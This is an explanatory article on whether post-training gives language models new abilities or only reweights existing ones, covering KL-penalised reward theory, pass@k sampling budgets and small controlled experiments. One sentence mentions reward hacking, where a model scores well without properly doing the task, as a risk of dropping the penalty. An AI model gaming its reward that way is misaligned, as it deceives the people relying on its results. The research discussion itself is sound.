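# Does fine-tuning change what a language model can do, or only which of its abilities it uses?

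## What fine-tuning is and what it might change

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers train a language model in two broad stages. During pretraining, they give it trillions of tokens from web pages, scientific papers and program code. After each batch, they slightly adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes, to raise the probability it assigns to the tokens that actually came next. The result is a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows, usually on far less data, and it turns the base model into the assistant or tool that people use. Fine-tuning is any single step of post-training.

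Researchers disagree about what post-training does to the abilities a model learned in pretraining. It could rewrite them, delete some, add others, or mostly change which ones the model uses.

### The usual order of training

The Allen Institute for AI publishes every stage of its Olmo models, so the amount of training in each stage is public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on selected material and a shorter stage on long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, these stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs, and post-training took about nine. Those nine days include learning-rate sweeps, evaluations and cluster failures, so the post-training that produced the final weights took even less time.

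Post-training usually has three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. Preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labelled. A common variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does this without a separate reward model to score answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates its own answers and is trained on the results of an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known solution to a maths problem.

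Each stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) trains a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, through these stages. It starts SFT from the model at the end of midtraining, DPO from the final SFT model and RLVR from the final DPO model. A comparison between a base model and a finished assistant therefore combines the effects of three different kinds of training.

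The amounts of data also differ. Tülu 3, an open recipe, uses about a million examples for SFT, about a million preference pairs, and only about ten thousand prompts for RLVR, according to Lambert's (2025) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. SFT keeps the pretraining objective, next-token prediction, but uses a learning rate ten to a hundred times smaller and leaves the user's prompt out of the loss, so the model learns to produce only the replies.

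The order of the training stages is a convention, and many developers depart from it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through SFT, large-scale RLVR, a second round of SFT on about 800,000 examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning. The distinction between base and fine-tuned models has also become less clear. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and worked reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. If a recent base model can reason step by step before fine-tuning, it may have learned to do so from the kind of material that SFT used to supply. In that case, its ability is little evidence of what models learn from raw web text.

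### A question that begets more questions

In Lambert's example, a base model given the text "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany? What is the capital of Italy?" After instruction tuning (SFT on instructions and replies), it answers "Paris". The base model's continuation is reasonable, since many web pages are lists of questions. Jan Leike headed alignment research at OpenAI when the company fine-tuned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), he gave a similar explanation for GPT-3's off-target replies, saying that the model guesses how the text would continue if it appeared on a random webpage.

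The fact about Paris stored in the network probably did not change between the two replies. Lambert shows the large base model Llama 3.1 405B completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It immediately produces George W. Bush, then digresses into executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which is the same base model after post-training, gives the same name, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. The base model already had the fact and, in some form, the ability to write a tidy two-sentence answer.

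OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests, as one way of thinking about it, that fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities which GPT-3 already had but which were hard to bring out through prompts alone. The reason given is that fine-tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and so could teach the model little that was new. This makes the claim plausible but doesn't measure what the model learned, and the premise is weaker now that some fine-tuning uses a larger share of compute. By Lambert's count, the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours against 2.8 million for pretraining its base model, or about 5%, and he expects the share to keep growing. The Paris example is also an easy case. It is much less obvious what fine-tuning changed in a model that solves competition mathematics only after RLVR, or in one that has stopped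 giving instructions for making a weapon.

### Parts of a network, and two ways to test them

Part of the evidence comes from inside the models, and describing it requires a few terms. Nearly all current language models are stacks of layers, often several dozen. The network holds a long list of numbers for each token of the input, and each layer reads and updates these lists. After the last layer, the network uses the final token's list to compute the probabilities of the next token. The numbers the network computes for a particular input are its activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. Each layer contains several attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When a model completes "The capital of France is", some head has to carry the information about France forward to "is", where the model predicts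 the next token. A circuit is a small set of such components that together perform one identifiable function.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. For example, researchers could record the activations for thousands of sentences, half true and half false, and train a probe to tell the two apart. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain information that correlates with whether a sentence is true. But the model may not use that information. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that probes detect correlations, not causes.

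Activation patching tests which parts of a model cause its output. Researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" and save the activations from both runs. They then run the France prompt again, but replace the output of a single head with what that head produced for Italy. If the model now answers "Rome", that head carries the information on which the answer depends. If it still answers "Paris", the head's output is not decisive here. Researchers can also patch activations from a fine-tuned model into its base model to investigate which components account for a difference in behaviour. However, Sharkey and colleagues point out that single neurons and heads tend to respond to several unrelated things at once, and that whole layers are too coarse a unit.

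### What could have happened to an ability

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) set out three hypotheses about what fine-tuning does to an ability that developers want to suppress. It might add a minimal transformation on top of the ability, delete the ability, or amplify the use of another ability in its place. The first and third leave the original ability in the weights. Fine-tuning can also make a model better at something, which is a fourth outcome to distinguish from these three.

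*Rerouting* changes when, or how strongly, the model uses an ability, but the ability itself remains stored. *Strengthening* makes the components behind an ability do the same job more accurately. *Erasure* removes the stored ability, so restoring it takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. *Creation* lets the trained model do something the base model could not do with any practical prompt or number of attempts.

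They predict different results in three kinds of test.

| Outcome | Brief retraining | Probes | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | A suppressed ability comes back within a few steps, much faster than a model without it can learn it | The information is about as readable after fine-tuning as before | The base model already succeeds in some attempts or under a better prompt; a suppressed ability may still surface now and then |
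| Strengthening | A small dose of training brings the base model much of the gain | The information is present in the base model and clearer afterwards | The base model succeeds seldom and the trained one often; the gap narrows as attempts accumulate |
| Erasure | Recovery is as slow as first learning | The probe finds no more than it does in a model that never had the ability | The fine-tuned model fails at any practical number of attempts where the base model succeeded |
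| Creation | The base model needs substantial training before it succeeds at all | The information appears only after fine-tuning | The base model fails at any practical number of attempts, whatever the prompt |

None of the three tests is conclusive alone. Sampling hardly separates rerouting from strengthening, because the base model succeeds some of the time in both cases; telling them apart requires examining the model's components. Claims of erasure and creation both rest on a failure to find something, which may be due to a poor prompt, a probe that is too simple or too few samples. Positive results can mislead too. Ten random guesses at a four-way multiple-choice question include the right option about 94% of the time. A few steps of retraining may also teach an easy skill afresh, so a relearning test needs a comparison model that never had the ability.

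The answer may also differ between abilities in the same model. A single training run may teach a model to recall facts in a question-and-answer format, strengthen its arithmetic, suppress insults and overwrite some seldom-used skill. OpenAI saw a mild version of this with InstructGPT. Human raters much preferred its answers to GPT-3's, but its scores fell on some academic language tasks, a loss OpenAI called an "alignment tax". OpenAI largely prevented the drop by mixing a small fraction of the pretraining data back into the reinforcement learning. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the affected skills had been fading from the weights or the model had only stopped using them.

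### What "capability" means

Whether fine-tuning seems to have given a model a new capability can depend on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a base model solves a certain problem in 1% of attempts, and its fine-tuned version solves it in 60%. Judged on a single attempt, fine-tuning seems to have added the capability. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a hundred attempts, this is 63% for the base model and practically 100% for the fine-tuned one, so the base model seems to have had the capability already.

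A model's abilities can be judged by what it does on the first try, by what it does in many tries, or by what a probe can read from its activations. Jain and colleagues use the third approach, defining a model as possessing a capability if a linear readout at some layer, not necessarily the last, yields the right result for every input in a given domain. The domain matters because a model may succeed on one kind of input and fail on another. An 8-bit adder can add only 8-bit numbers, and a model that recognises the mood of an English text may fail on a Finnish one.

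In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) show how far the knowledge readable from a model's activations can differ from the knowledge it expresses in its outputs. They asked three open models of seven to nine billion parameters roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who is married to whom or who wrote which book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They then paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. The scores came either from the model's own output probabilities or from a probe on its activations, trained on other questions. Measured with the probe, knowledge was on average 40% higher than with the best output-based score, and the difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even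 though the model never produced that answer in the 1,000 samples.

So pass@k can miss something that a probe finds. This result is easy to overstate, because the probe scores an answer that the experimenters supply, and recognising a name is easier than producing it. All three models had also been instruction-tuned, so even if post-training improves access to stored facts, it had not made all of them accessible.

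A model's abilities can also include whatever a little more training brings out. This sense of ability matters most for safety, because anyone who has the weights can do the training. It is also the broadest sense, and it needs a limit on "a little", since with enough training the base model can learn almost anything. Jain and colleagues rely on this sense when they conclude that fine-tuning seldom alters underlying abilities. In their experiments, small models regained seemingly lost abilities after a few more training steps.

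Much of the disagreement over whether fine-tuning adds capabilities comes from people using "capability" in different senses. People who judge a model by its first attempts at a task will find new capabilities after nearly every successful run, while those who count anything encoded in its activations as a capability will find very few new ones.

The best-known claim in the field has this problem. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment, their word for the later stages of training, teaches it which formats to use with people. If that is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a capable assistant. They tested this by fine-tuning a base model on a thousand well-chosen examples.

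They did not define "knowledge" or "capabilities", and Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, attribute much of the later disagreement to the missing definitions. Supporters of the hypothesis have pointed to how few examples adaptation takes, how few weights it has to change, or how well a good prompt works without any training. Critics say the hypothesis implies that performance should level off after light fine-tuning, but on many tasks it keeps rising.

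Lambert is one of these critics, but that label doesn't fully describe his view. He thinks the hypothesis is wrong because reinforcement learning on maths problems can raise a base model's scores on a range of reasoning tests, which he doesn't consider superficial. Yet he also describes post-training as extracting potential the base model already has. He expects that description to remain correct for light recipes, but is much less sure of it for frontier models, whose developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

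## What theory says about reweighting and new ability

One argument that post-training mostly brings out existing abilities comes from the mathematics of training on rewards. Developers usually penalise the model for moving away from the base model, the one they started with. In the best possible outcome under this penalty, the probability of a response is exactly its probability in the base model multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward, so a response the base model could never give stays impossible. Researchers disagree about how far this result applies to real models, which only approximate the optimum and for which almost no response is strictly impossible.

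### Reward minus a penalty

Call the prompt *x* and a complete response *y*. The base model gives that response probability *p*₀(*y*|*x*), and the trained model gives it *q*(*y*|*x*). The reward *R*(*x*, *y*) is a score for the response. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has moved. It is the average of log(*q*/*p*₀) over responses drawn from the trained model, so it is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model favours responses that the base model seldom gives. The positive number β sets the price of that distance. For each prompt, the aim is to choose *q* so as to maximise

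average reward − β × KL(*q* ‖ *p*₀).

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, derive the solution, which was already known from earlier work on reinforcement learning. Suppose we add a sliver of probability to one response. The objective then changes at the rate *R* − β[log(*q*/*p*₀) + 1]. At the maximum this rate must be the same for every response, because otherwise we could do better by moving probability from a response with a low rate to one with a high rate. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for *q* gives

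*q*(*y*|*x*) = *p*₀(*y*|*x*) × exp(*R*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*).

Here exp is the exponential function, and *Z*(*x*) is the sum of *p*₀ × exp(*R*/β) over all possible responses. Dividing by *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. The trained model stays close to the base model when β is large and concentrates on the highest-scoring responses when β is small.

### One in a hundred and one in a million

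Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and β is 0.2. The factor is exp(5), or about 148, for a right answer and exp(0), or 1, for a wrong one. If the base model answers correctly with probability 0.01, *Z* is 0.01 × 148 + 0.99 × 1, or about 2.47. The trained model's probability of a right answer is then 1.48/2.47, or about 0.60. If the base model's probability is 0.000001, *Z* is barely above 1, and the trained model's probability is only about 0.00015.

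The base model would also have found the right answer with repeated sampling, as in the earlier example with the same success rates, so the rise from 1% to 60% looks like a new skill only on a single attempt. The formula also multiplies the probability of every right response by the same number, here about 60, so the trained model has no method that the base model lacked. If the base model reached the answer by algebra nine times as often as by drawing a diagram, the trained model does too.

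The penalty explains why the rarer answer gains so little. Raising an answer's probability from 1% to 60% adds 0.59 to the average reward and incurs a penalty of about 0.42, for a net gain. Raising the one-in-a-million answer to 60% would add 0.60 but incur a penalty of about 1.5.

With these settings, a right answer ends up more likely than not if its base probability is above roughly 0.7%. Li and Liu use the same reasoning to explain why abilities can seem to appear suddenly during reward training. A rare response becomes more likely than a common one once its advantage in reward, divided by β, is large enough to make up for its lower base probability. Scores on a benchmark with many problems near that threshold could therefore jump sharply even though training has only reweighted responses the model could already give.

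The result depends heavily on β, though. At β = 0.07, the one-in-a-million answer would also rise to about 60%. So rare abilities can become common under this formula, which gives how strong the reward must be relative to the penalty for that to happen.

### Accessible support and the four regimes

The support of a model is the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero. For a language model this set is nearly useless as a measure of ability. The last step of the computation, the softmax, turns the network's scores into probabilities and gives every token at least a tiny one. Almost any string therefore has some chance of appearing, including a correct proof of an unsolved theorem. (Common sampling settings do cut off the least likely tokens, but then the support depends on the settings as well as on the model.)

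Li and Liu therefore replace it with *accessible support*, the set of behaviours a model can produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. In their terms, post-training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours already in this set more reliable, and creates one if it changes the set. They describe four regimes.

In *demonstration-covered elicitation*, the base model already produces the behaviour regularly and the training data contain many examples of it. This category includes much instruction following, formatting and style, and SFT and reinforcement learning may give similar results here. *Tail reweighting* concerns behaviours that the base model rarely shows on a single try but does show under repeated sampling, like the 1% answer above. In a small example from *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got 29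 grade-school maths problems wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when it had 64 attempts at each.

*Barrier-crossing discovery* covers behaviours that require a long run of unlikely steps. A model that gets each of twenty steps right half the time will complete the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If something checks each step and lets the model retry, the model needs about two attempts per step, or forty in all. Search procedures, rewards for intermediate steps, tools and interaction with an environment can all help in this way, and Li and Liu count such gains as creation. In the *unsupported* regime, the base model has no chance of producing the behaviour, so there is nothing to reward, and ordinary demonstrations contain no examples of it to imitate. Changing that requires new information, for example from further pretraining.

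SFT and reinforcement learning can each fall under more than one regime. Li and Liu argue that the usual labels, imitation for SFT and discovery for reinforcement learning, do not settle whether training created an ability. SFT copies its examples, which may come from a stronger model or from a long search that the base model could not have done alone. Reinforcement learning under a strong penalty may only amplify what the base model already does. An experiment that compares SFT on ordinary human answers with reinforcement learning that uses a checker therefore varies both the training method and the supply of good solutions. A fairer comparison would use SFT on answers that the same checker had selected.

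I find this part of their argument convincing.

The borders between the regimes are harder to defend. The twenty-step solution lies in the tail for someone who can run several million attempts and behind a barrier for everyone else. Li and Liu accept that the regions depend on the base model, the sampling method, the evaluation and the computing budget, and that accessible support has no single correct estimator. If the budget also includes training, the concept becomes even looser unless the amount of training is capped. Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead measure the budget in information, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with the model's help.

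### How the budget decides the verdict

The chance of seeing the one-in-a-million answer depends heavily on the number of attempts. Training under the formula raises its probability per attempt to about 0.00015, which gives the following chances of seeing it at least once.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | What a tester would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 1.5% | Neither model can do it |
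| 8,192 | 0.8% | 70% | Training probably created the ability |
| 5,000,000 | 99% | practically 100% | The base model could do it all along |

The models are the same in every row. The middle row uses a realistic number of attempts, because Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, use up to 8,192 per problem on maths benchmarks. They calculate that if a model fails all 8,192, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.00037, or one in 2,700 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A claim that fine-tuning created an ability therefore needs to state the number of attempts, and it can only mean that the base model's success rate was below some limit.

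### The support-preservation argument

Wu and colleagues are the best-known source for the claim that RLVR keeps a model close to its original abilities. They argue that RLVR rewards only responses the model produces. If a right answer never appears during training, it earns no reward, and nothing directly raises its probability.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*). If every response is wrong, all the rewards equal the average and have no effect on the model. With groups of 16, a prompt that the base model solves 1% of the time yields at least one right answer in about 15% of groups. For the one-in-a-million prompt, this happens in about one group in 60,000, so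 in practice training on that prompt alone would probably not achieve even the small gain that the formula allows.

Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, restate the 2025 argument as a theorem. It concerns the set of right answers whose probability exceeds a small threshold, too small to detect from the samples drawn in training. According to the theorem, any answer above the threshold after training with standard algorithms was already above it in the base model. Lee and colleagues conclude that conventional RLVR is fundamentally unable to widen this set.

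The current version of *The Invisible Leash?* proves a different result. For rewards of 0 and 1 and the ideal formula, Wu and colleagues show that strict support stays the same and no right answer becomes less likely, so the set of questions whose chance of success exceeds a given threshold cannot shrink. In the worked example, the rare answer's probability rises from 0.000001 to 0.00015, crossing a threshold of 0.0001. The penalty alone therefore cannot justify the theorem that Lee and colleagues restate. The theorem also needs the premise that answers too rare to appear in training gain nothing from it, a claim about sampling and learning that may not hold. In the current version, the "leash" is mainly an empirical finding that, under large sampling budgets, the RLVR models Wu and colleagues tested lost more solvable problems than they gained.

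Lee and colleagues accept the theorem and try to get around it by changing what the penalty pulls the model towards. They multiply the base model's probabilities by a guide function that favours unusual responses, and prove that a large enough boost can bring any given right answer above the threshold. The proof gives no way to find that answer, since nobody knows in advance which rare responses are right. In practice they use signs such as the model's uncertainty about its next token, and they report gains on maths benchmarks with both one attempt and 256.

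### Shared weights

The ideal formula is hard to reconcile with the losses that Wu and colleagues measured. If it described training exactly, every right answer would become at least as likely as before, so pass@k could not fall for any number of attempts. But base models sometimes overtake their trained versions when both get many attempts.

One explanation is that problems share methods. In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Yinuo Liu (2026) treats a language model as choosing from a fixed list of strategies, with training shifting probability towards those that succeed most often on average. Suppose that 90 problems in 100 can be solved only with algebra and the other ten only with a diagram, and that the base model picks algebra 70% of the time. It solves 66% of the problems on the first attempt and 99.7% within ten. If training raises the share of algebra to 99.9%, first-attempt accuracy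 rises to 90%, but accuracy within ten attempts falls to about 90% because the model almost never uses a diagram.

Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in average first-attempt accuracy makes at least one problem harder. The title's claim that every gain involves a loss is stronger than the theorem. If one strategy works at least as well as the others on every problem, the model can move to it without making any problem harder. Even where some problems do become harder, the base model does not necessarily overtake the trained one. Liu also concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the frontier of reasoning, but this depends heavily on the set-up, in which the model has a fixed list of strategies and cannot acquire new ones.

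Sharing weights across prompts can also help. The ideal formula adjusts the probability of each complete response separately, while real training changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. In the earlier example, a solution has twenty steps, each right half the time. Applied to complete solutions, the formula with β = 0.2 raises success from about one in a million to about 140 in a million. If the model trains on one-step problems instead, the same formula raises success on them from 50% to 99.3%. If that improvement carried over in full to each step of the long problem, the model would solve it 87% of the time.

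The example shows how training could make a practically unreachable answer routine without ever having sampled it, though it generously assumes full transfer. The model could already perform the individual steps, so an observer might call this strengthening, while someone who looks only at complete solutions would call it creation. Wu and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis, which they did not test, for the few tasks on which their trained models made gains. They suggest that the base model could perform the separate operations but rarely combined them. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a more dramatic case, in which a small model solved no problems of a certain type in 128 attempts, then solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages.

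### Repeated rounds and weaker penalties

The formula also assumes one fixed reference model. Some developers replace it with the latest version of the model during training, which resets the penalty to zero. Wu and colleagues list these resets as a feature of ProRL, a recipe for long reinforcement learning runs. If each round reached the ideal optimum with β = 0.2, the probability of the one-in-a-million answer would rise to 0.015% after the first round, 2% after the second and 77% after the third. A few rounds that each look like modest reweighting would therefore make a practically absent behaviour the usual one.

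Lee and colleagues note that other developers drop the penalty, and warn that this can lead to reward hacking, where a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly. Without the penalty, any model that always answers correctly is optimal, however far it is from the base model. Training is then limited only by which responses the model samples and how the updates change its weights. The formula assumes the penalty, so it cannot show that a model trained without the penalty gained nothing new.

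### What theory can rule out

One firm result from theory is that training on rewards cannot teach a task if no response in training ever earns a reward and no demonstrations, partial credit or other outside help are available. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, credits Davis and Recht with making this explicit for a family of RLVR algorithms. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) proves a related result, that a single idealised update cannot produce a correct response that previously had zero probability, but cautions that this is not an exact description of GRPO training. The first result applies only if no response earns a reward on any problem in the training set, so a model that fails every hard problem might still learn to solve them if it can learn something useful from easier ones.

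Fitting the formula does not prove that a gain was only reweighting. Li and Liu show that even SFT fits it if we define a response's reward as β times the log of the ratio of its probability in the demonstrations to its probability under the base model. A reward can be defined in the same way for any change between two models with the same support, including one that adds a great deal of new knowledge. The formula constrains the outcome only when the rewards and β are fixed in advance. Then, if a model's success on a problem rises far more than the formula allows, something else must have contributed, such as transfer from other problems or a reset of the reference model.

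Researchers have to find out by experiment how often the base model succeeds and how far learning on one problem carries over to another. For most released models, the base model's success rate is hard to interpret because outsiders don't know what the pretraining data contained. Researchers can avoid that difficulty by pretraining small models on data they have chosen.

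## Controlled experiments on models with known training

A researcher who writes the pretraining data knows which skills a model could have learned and how often each one appeared in training. They can also train a second model on data that lacks a given skill, as the comparison that probes and relearning tests need. They can even skip pretraining and write a skill directly into the weights. But the models in these experiments are small and the skills are simple, such as counting letters.

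### A counter that learned to add one

Jain and colleagues used both methods. They built a model that counts how often the letter *a* occurs in a string, using Tracr, a software library that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They also trained small models from scratch on strings from a formal grammar, a set of rules that builds strings by replacing symbols with other symbols. Each string started with special tokens for a task and a letter and ended with the right answer. The models learned several counting and indexing tasks, including counting *a*s.

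Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to count *b*s. In some runs, they planted a shortcut by giving every fine-tuning string exactly one more *b* than it had *a*s. A model could learn to count *b*s, or it could keep counting *a*s and add one. Both methods give five for a string with four *a*s and five *b*s, but for a string with four *a*s and nine *b*s, the shortcut still gives five instead of nine.

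Which method a model learned depended on how often its pretraining included counting *b*s. When *b* was the letter to count in only 0.1% of the pretraining counting examples, the fine-tuned model did well only on test strings that kept the one-letter difference, so it had learned to add one. With enough pretraining examples of counting *b*s, the model learned to count them properly, even when many but not all of the fine-tuning strings allowed the shortcut.

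Jain and colleagues call a small change to an ability's output a *wrapper*. They call an ability *strongly relevant* to a new task if some wrapper gives the right answer on every input the task allows, and *weakly relevant* if this works only on the fine-tuning examples. Counting *a*s is weakly relevant to counting *b*s, because adding one to the number of *a*s gives the number of *b*s only when the planted pattern holds.

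The best evidence that the model's ability to count *a*s survived fine-tuning comes from pruning. The researchers searched the fine-tuned model for the neurons whose removal most improved its counting of *a*s, and deleted them. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability, while accuracy on the new task fell. Deleting so few neurons can hardly create a letter counter, so the ability must still have been there. Probing supports the same conclusion. In most conditions, a linear probe could recover the number of *a*s from the fine-tuned model's activations, with much the same pattern from layer to layer as before fine-tuning.

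They also introduced a relearning test, reverse fine-tuning, which trains the fine-tuned model on its original task again. After 10,000 steps of training to count *b*s, models with a strongly relevant ability needed only 100 to 1,000 steps to count *a*s well again, while models with a weakly relevant ability needed about 3,000. The control, a model pretrained to count *b*s and learning to count *a*s for the first time, took 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates.

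In the weakly relevant case, a model that had once learned the skill needed about a third less training than the control. That advantage is much smaller than Jain and colleagues' word "revival" suggests. But the control could already count one letter, and a model that couldn't count at all would presumably have taken longer.

The effect of fine-tuning depends a good deal on the learning rate. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At the higher rate, probes read the old count less well in models that had barely practised counting *b*s. The change can be seen directly in the Tracr model, because its attention is easy to inspect. As compiled, the model draws information only from the *a*s in the string, and it still did so after fine-tuning at the lower rate. At the higher rate its attention pattern changed, but only when the fine-tuning data contained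 no shortcut.

The planted shortcut also made a wrapper the easy solution. If adding 1 to a count the model already computes fits every training example, there is little pressure during training to learn anything more elaborate. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that gentle fine-tuning makes a small edit when a small edit is enough to fit the training data.

### Stories without twists

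Jain and colleagues repeated the test with text closer to ordinary language. They pretrained models on TinyStories-Instruct, a set of simple English stories written to instructions, so that the models could write stories with features such as foreshadowing, a bad ending or a plot twist. They then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. One method filtered the twists out of the training data, and two others also changed the data in another way. Finally, they trained the models to write twists again and used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to judge how many of their stories had one. The control was a model that had seen no twists in pretraining.

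| How the model was made to stop | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, higher learning rate | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering + randomisation, higher rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering + mix & match, higher rate | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering, lower rate | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Filtering + randomisation, lower rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
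| Filtering + mix & match, lower rate | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Control: no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Three of the models that had supposedly stopped writing twists still produced them in 44% to 69% of their stories, so their quick return to 80% or more is weak evidence of hidden abilities. As a rough baseline, the classifier found twists in 12% of stories by the control, which had never learned to write them. The two randomisation models are the fairest test, because they started level with the control. After 30 steps they produced twists in 56% and 44% of their stories, against the control's 31%, and after 300 steps in 69% and 81%, against 44%. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up.

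These percentages probably come from very few stories. All but one are multiples of a sixteenth, as they would be if each came from a sample of sixteen. If so, the gap between 44% and 31% is two stories. Noise in samples that small would also explain why one model fell from 88% to 50% while it was being trained to write *more* twists.

Two other measurements are better evidence that the ability persisted. During retraining, the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached. Probes could also still detect twists from activations at intermediate layers, with almost no information lost at the lower learning rate and somewhat more at the higher one.

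### Teaching a model to combine functions

To test whether fine-tuning can add an ability, researchers need a task that a small edit to the model won't solve. Many have chosen composition, which requires a model to chain skills it already has separately.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught 25 string functions with meaningless names to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For example, func_16 collapses repeated letters, so "aabb" becomes "ab", and func_15 puts each letter in angle quotation marks. They had the model write worked solutions with the definitions in view, then trained it on the correct solutions with the definitions removed. After that, the model saw only the names, so it could answer only from what it had learned.

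In the next stage they split the functions into two groups. They trained models on nested calls, such as func_15(func_16("aabb")), using functions from one group, and tested them on nested calls using functions from the other. The models had already learned each test function individually but had not been trained to combine them. They trained some models by reinforcement learning with GRPO, rewarding the correct final string. They trained others by rejection fine-tuning, a form of SFT in which a model is trained on its own correct attempts at each problem. Both methods use the same answer check to select solutions, which meets Li and Liu's objection to many such comparisons.

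| Functions nested in the test | RL on single functions | Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | RL on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 25% | 15% | 64% |
| 3 | near zero | at most 2.6% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs also raised accuracy on four nested functions from about 1% to 15%. Reinforcement learning on single functions gave about 90% accuracy on single functions but almost none on nested ones. Applying two functions in a row with 90% accuracy each would have solved about 81% of pairs, so that model lacked the ability to combine functions. The mistakes on triples support this. Before training on pairs, more than half of the wrong answers came from ignoring the nesting altogether. After reinforcement learning on pairs, none did, and most of the remaining errors were in applying a single function.

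Yuan and colleagues regard this as a new skill, partly because of their results from repeated sampling. For single functions and pairs, the earlier model catches up with more attempts, as it should if training had only reweighted its answers. With five nested functions, the trained model's lead grows from 4 percentage points on one attempt to about 25 on 1,024. This growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because a lead can also widen over that range under pure reweighting if the earlier model's success rate is low enough, as in the worked example with the one-in-a-million answer.

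The result of their transfer test is harder to explain away. In Countdown, a player combines given integers with arithmetic to reach a target. A model that knew the basic Countdown steps solved 17% of problems with three integers. After reinforcement learning on nested string functions, it solved 35%. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this only to 20%, and a model that had learned to nest functions but not the basic steps of Countdown failed completely. This training never rewarded a Countdown answer, so the gain must have come through weights that the two tasks share.

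The functions were new to Llama, but it had almost certainly been trained on nested calls, which are common in program code, a standard part of pretraining data. The first stage then trained the model on single calls only, after which it tended to ignore nesting. Reinforcement learning may therefore have partly restored a habit that the first stage had suppressed, which would be rerouting. The comparisons all start from the model after that first stage, so they can't show whether this happened.

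*Debugging code world models* (2026) tests nesting on the same string functions, keeping only those with at least 90% accuracy on their own. Their average accuracy was 95.3%, so if errors were independent, five in a row should succeed about 79% of the time, but only 25% did. With functions on numbers, lists and other non-string data, accuracy at depth five was 100%, though on only ten examples per category. So some of the difficulty at greater depth comes from handling strings, and low scores on deep problems may understate how well a model has learned to combine functions.

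### Shortcuts that pretraining never contained

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoid the uncertainty about Llama by pretraining a transformer from scratch on a rewriting game. Each rule contracts a short string to a single symbol (*ae* to *c*, for example, or *bc* to *a*) or does the reverse. The pretraining data consists of chains of these single steps. The later task is to contract a long word to one symbol within 256 tokens, and the reward depends only on the format and the final symbol.

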